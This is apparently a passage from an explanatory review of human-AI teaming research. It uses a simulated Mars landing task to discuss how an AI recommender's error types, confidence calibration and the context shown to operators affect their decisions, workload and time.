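Two AIs with the same reliability can affect their users very differently, depending on whether they tend to raise false alarms or miss real dangers. In one of the studies that Rein and colleagues analysed, students flew a simulated aircraft with one of two aids, both 60% reliable. One aid caught every fault but also gave an alarm 80% of the time when nothing was wrong. The other gave no false alarms but caught only 20% of the faults. Compared with having no aid, the aid with false alarms lowered performance by 2.2 and 2.4 standard deviations on two measures. The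 aid that missed faults lowered it by 1.0 on one measure and raised it by 0.4 on the other. But in a similar study by the same group, with aids that were 64% reliable, the two types of error did about the same harm.

The kind of errors an AI makes also affects where people look. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' gaze as they flew simulated drones and watched the ground. With an aid that tended to miss faults, pilots looked less at the ground, presumably because they had to check the drone's systems themselves. With an equally reliable aid that tended to give false alarms, pilots were slower to look at those systems when an alert sounded.

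If the Mars AI sometimes wrongly approved landings but never wrongly rejected them, an operator who knew this could trust every "abort" and check the storm map only for "go" recommendations. If the AI erred equally in both directions, the operator would need to check every recommendation, even at the same 60% reliability.

An AI's mistakes can also be easier or harder to spot at the same error rate. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, kept an AI's accuracy at 70% and varied only how well its stated confidence matched its correctness. Participants drove two simulated robots, chose the one that responded with less delay, and then saw the AI's choice and confidence before deciding again. The analysis covers 80 people who made 100 decisions each. When the AI was usually more confident in its correct answers, changes from wrong to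 right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about four to one (43% to 11%). When its confidence was a poor guide, the two were almost equal (28% to 26%). The paper describes these figures as shares of all changes, but they add up to only 54% in each condition, so the ratios are safer to use than the percentages.

A storm map can make an AI's errors visible, and frequent errors are easier to notice than rare ones. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) varied reliability in experiments with recommender systems, simulated teammates and robots. In the two recommender studies, with 526 and 529 participants, explanations and user control could lead people to trust the system too much, and lower reliability reduced this overtrust. In a later experiment with 119 people, lower reliability could help users adjust their trust because they encountered several errors.

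Making an AI less reliable on purpose would be a poor way to keep operators alert, because it adds errors they have to catch. Suppose operators accept 95% of a 90% reliable AI's correct recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. The team is then right 88.5% of the time. If designers lowered the AI's reliability to 80%, acceptance of wrong recommendations would have to fall below about 38% for the team to do better. Showing operators many failures during practice could give them some of the same experience without adding errors to real decisions.

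The Mars experiments changed several of these things at once. The 60% AI failed more often than the perfect one, its failures followed the weather, and only the context groups could see that weather. The 10-point gain was therefore measured only with errors that were frequent, patterned and visible. To separate these effects, researchers could give everyone a 90% AI and vary whether its failures follow the weather or occur at random, and whether the storm map shows the conditions in which it fails. Repeating the experiment with a 75% AI would show whether the error rate matters when the pattern and visibility of errors are held constant.

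## Workload, time and how much context to show

An operator who studies a storm map before every landing will get through fewer landings. In the Mars experiments, people with context found the task more demanding and took longer over it. They had no time limit, so the extra work did them little harm. Experiments with busy human teams suggest that the same work can hurt decisions when time is short, and that designers have to choose which context to show.

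### What context cost the Mars participants

After the ten landings, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was. Srivastava and colleagues show results for four of its six scales:

| Scale | Effect of context, perfect AI | Effect of context, 60% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | higher | higher (F = 6.5, p ≈ 0.002) |
| Effort | higher | higher (F = 3.6, p ≈ 0.03) |
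| Frustration | lower | no significant change (F = 0.7, p ≈ 0.49) |
| Perceived success | higher | no significant change (F = 0.5, p ≈ 0.59) |

They report no significance tests for the perfect AI and only F values for the imperfect one. The p-values here are calculated from those F values, assuming the same statistical model as for the other measures.

In their discussion, Srivastava and colleagues write that context makes work with an unreliable AI more frustrating and raises people's confidence in their own performance with either AI, but their tests for the 60% AI support neither claim. The confidence ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. With the perfect AI, people given context felt more successful but decided no better in the end. Context did improve decisions with the 60% AI, though it did not make people feel significantly more successful. Participants received no feedback,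 so they had little basis for rating themselves.

The preprint describes the benefits as coming "without much added workload", but its conclusion lists increased workload as a cost. The data fit the conclusion better. In phase 2, the increase in mental demand was almost as clear as the main benefit, which was that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Context accounted for about 14% of the variation between people in mental demand and 17% of the variation in accepting wrong recommendations.

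Explanations may not be much less demanding for people than task context. In Srivastava and Feigh's four-group comparison of 2024, people given context rated mental demand and effort slightly higher than people given explanations did, but the only significant difference was in mental demand, between people with some support and people with none.

A rise in mental demand can sometimes help. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026), people tend to perform best at moderate workload, because very easy tasks lead to boredom and lapses of attention. An operator who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row might benefit from having more to do, but the same extra work could overload an operator who is already handling an emergency.

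### Why other studies found no extra workload

Mars participants with context reported more work, which is unsurprising because they had three more screens to look at and one more judgment to make. Information can also reduce work if people would otherwise have to search for it or figure out what a system is doing.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on automation in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. They concluded that transparency showed promise for improving awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the designers had built the new information into the main display.

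The review is only indirect evidence about shared context. It defines transparency as seeing into the automation, including what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A storm map shows none of these. The review also records only whether each study found an increase, a decrease or no effect, and a small study can easily miss a moderate rise in workload.

Later work on ships is consistent with this. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in autonomous collision avoidance affected awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Together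 with the review, this suggests that the context made the Mars task more demanding partly because the researchers showed it on separate screens and required a judgment, and that a better display could reduce the extra demand.

### How much longer the landings took

Srivastava and Feigh also timed the landings and report that control participants took "roughly 3 seconds" to complete the task. That can hardly be right, since it would allow only half a second to look at each of the six charts, with no time for anything else. Three minutes is more plausible, since ten landings would then take half an hour, but that is a guess. The ranking of the groups is safer to use than the reported time.

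Landings took longer as participants received more support, mainly because they had to rate each chart. A designer could therefore avoid much of the delay by showing the storm map and leaving out the ratings, whose benefit is unclear.

Whether the remaining delay is worth it depends on what happens to the cases an operator doesn't reach. Suppose an operator without context handles 20 cases an hour and gets 70% of them right, which makes 14 correct decisions. With context, the operator gets 80% right but works more slowly. If unreviewed cases go undecided, the operator has to handle 17.5 cases an hour to get 14 right, so each decision can take at most 14% longer. If the AI's recommendation takes effect in unreviewed cases and is right 60% of the time, the operator needs to review only 10 of the 20. The operator gets 8 of those right and the AI gets 6 of the other 10 right, which again makes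 14, so each decision can take twice as long.

Both calculations assume that people with context stay 80% accurate when they have to hurry. The Mars experiments had no time limit, so they did not test this. People in a hurry might click through the weather screens, or look at the storm without working out what it means for the landing. Without that initial judgment, they would be less likely to notice a wrong recommendation. Emergencies are also when people most need help. *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information* describes planning an emergency descent as too hard for pilots to do well in the time available, but too open-ended for automation to do perfectly every time.

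Giving people the context before they need it can reduce the delay. In *Beyond Recommendations*, the pilots who decided faster had received continuous support during normal flight and recommendations once the emergency began. An operator could likewise follow the storms while the probe is still hours from landing.

### Shared displays in busy teams

The clearest evidence on workload comes from human teams. In *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1999), 18 pairs defended a simulated air base. An intelligence officer identified incoming aircraft from three sensors that sometimes disagreed, and an air commander decided which to shoot down. Teams earned reward points for destroying enemy aircraft and penalty points for letting them through.

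Six teams had no shared display, so teammates had to talk to each other. In another six, teammates could see everything on each other's screens. The other six had an abstracted display, which added only the information each role needed from the other. For example, the intelligence officer saw which aircraft were closest to the base and how reliable each sensor was, but not the commander's whole radar picture. Each team played with up to three, six and nine aircraft on the screen at once.

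The type of display made no significant difference with up to three aircraft. With nine, teams with the full display earned fewer rewards and incurred more penalties than the others. Teams with the abstracted display had the fewest penalties when busy, and earned about as many rewards as teams with no shared display.

The full display did improve coordination in one sense. More than half of the aircraft the intelligence officers identified were ones the commander had asked about, compared with less than a fifth in the other groups. Teams with the full display still scored worst, so following a teammate's requests more closely does not guarantee better performance.

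The results are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because Bolstad and Endsley analysed 162 trials as if they were independent when they came from only 18 teams, six per display. Averaged over all workloads, the abstracted display did not lead to significantly fewer penalties than no shared display, so the evidence against the full display is stronger than the evidence for the abstracted one. Teams with the full display also had to look across at a second monitor, whereas the abstracted information appeared on each person's own screen, so some of the full display's harm may have come from looking back and forth.

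In an earlier study, Bolstad and Endsley found that teams did worse while they had a full shared display. After it was taken away, these teams did better than teams that got the full display second. Bolstad and Endsley think the display taught people how their teammate's job worked. If so, an operator might study all of an AI's inputs in training and see fewer of them on the job.

This experiment also helps to interpret one from the Mars group, in which Srivastava, Kolb and Feigh (2024) varied how abstract or detailed the context in the landing task was. In their summary of that study, Srivastava and Feigh say that performance, shared awareness and trust were robust to the change, and that context helps even in "overwhelming levels of detail". The summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, so we can't tell how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The trust result is also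 weak, because context had hardly affected trust in the earlier experiments.

If participants again had no time limit, detail would have done little harm because they could read it slowly. Bolstad and Endsley likewise found no difference between displays when teams had few aircraft to handle. The two studies are compatible, and neither supports showing a busy operator overwhelming detail.

### More relevant information, no better decisions

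*Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making* (Marusich et al., 2016) tested whether showing people only relevant information is enough to prevent overload. In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory sent units to capture targets on a map. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and participants received one, five or nine reports of its location. Each report was right half the time and otherwise off by one square, so participants could often work out the exact location by combining several reports.

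The extra reports did not help participants. They took 19 seconds on average to capture a target with one report and 21 seconds with five or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly became much faster when it had more of them, so the extra reports contained useful information that people could not use in the time they had.

In the second experiment, 28 pairs of students divided the work between an intelligence officer, who interpreted the reports, and an operations officer, who moved the units. In some pairs each person saw only the information for their own role, and in the others both saw everything. Both people rated their awareness and trust on four-point scales:

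| | Own role's information | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness | 3.32 | 3.04 |
| Trust in partner | 3.76 | 3.42 |

Sharing everything did not significantly change how quickly pairs captured targets. Awareness and trust fell significantly (p = 0.006 and p = 0.02), but the analysis treated the two members of a pair as independent, which overstates the evidence. Marusich and colleagues point out that people may have only felt less aware. They suggest that people who could see their partner's information second-guessed the partner's decisions and so trusted them less.

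People are supposed to second-guess an AI recommender sometimes. If the AI is wrong four times in ten, lower trust could be an improvement, and this experiment did not measure whether people doubted their partners at the right moments. The finding about speed applies more directly to AI recommenders, since an operator who is checking an AI's inputs has less time for other tasks.

The same experiment also tested the effect of false information. The reports came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs captured targets in 11.2 seconds on average when the display labelled the sources correctly, 13.2 seconds with no labels and 17.0 seconds when the labels were swapped. Pairs were significantly slower with swapped labels than with no labels, but not significantly faster with correct ones. A designer who adds a reliability figure to a storm map should therefore be confident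 that the figure is right.

### How much a team has to share

In Endsley's account of shared awareness, team members need to share only the information their common goals require. The National Academies committee accordingly recommends tailoring displays to each role to reduce overload. It also suggests letting people turn a view of their teammates' information on and off, and showing what the information means for each role. For example, the same storm might delay an air commander's flights and block an army officer's supply vehicles.

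Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues go further in their theory of distributed situation awareness. They treat awareness as spread across a whole system of people and equipment, and argue that team members need compatible rather than identical awareness. In the air-defence task, for instance, both officers used the positions of the radar aircraft, but the intelligence officer needed them only to judge how far to trust each sensor.

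An AI recommender and its operator are an unusual team because both have to decide whether the probe should land. Their information needs therefore overlap more than those of a commander and an intelligence officer, but they can still need the information in different forms. The AI may use wind speeds at 40 altitudes to compute a trajectory, while the operator needs to know whether the wind is too strong for the parachute.

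The two accounts lead to much the same display. Results from the abstracted display cannot show which account is right, because giving each officer only part of the other's information is consistent with both. A designer cannot tell from either account which items to include.

### A test for each item

An item of context can improve a decision by bearing on it directly, as a report of a damaged parachute does, or by revealing that the AI has made a mistake. An item that does neither can only take up attention, so a designer can check each item for these two uses.

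Most items could do so occasionally, which makes the frequency important. Let g be the share of cases in which seeing the item turns a wrong final decision into a right one, and h the share in which it turns a right one into a wrong one. If a wrong decision costs L and reading the item costs c, the item is worth showing every time when:

(g − h) × L > c

If an item takes five seconds to read and prevents one wrong landing in 1,000, operators spend about 83 minutes reading it for each wrong landing it prevents. That time is well spent if a wrong landing would lose the probe, but not if it would only cause a minute's delay.

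Here is how the test might sort some items in the landing task:

| Item | Could it change the decision? | Could it reveal an AI error? | When to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm near the landing site | Yes | Yes, if the AI misreads it | Always, before the recommendation |
| Age of the storm map | Yes, if it is old | Yes, if the AI used the same map | When the map is old |
| Damaged parachute | Yes | Yes, if the AI has no data on it | Whenever there is damage |
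| Satellite coverage | Only if it is poor | Only if it is poor | When it is poor |
| Wind speed at 40 altitudes | Only after analysis | Perhaps, to an expert | On request |

Showing an item only under certain conditions saves attention, but someone has to set those conditions. A badly chosen threshold can mislead, as the red warnings about slightly wet runways did in *Beyond Recommendations*. The operator also needs to know whether a missing warning means that nothing is wrong or that the system has no data.

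Letting operators choose what information to see can also lead to worse decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice. Those who could request any or all of the available forecast information did worse than those who received a fixed selection. Systems should probably offer on request only the items an expert would know when to ask for.

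An item's value also depends on what the display already shows. A second storm map from the same satellite data would pass the test on its own but add nothing to the first. Designers should therefore test an item by adding it to the current display or removing it from there. The Mars experiments did not do this, because everyone with context saw all three screens. Since the AI failed in particular weather, the storm screen may have provided most of the benefit while the other two mainly added work. Removing one screen at a time would show which ones people needed.

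Finally, the people in such a test have to be as busy as real operators. In the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the computer program used the extra reports well, but people with 15 seconds per target did not. A designer could use a program to rule out items that contain no useful information, then test the rest with operators under realistic time pressure.
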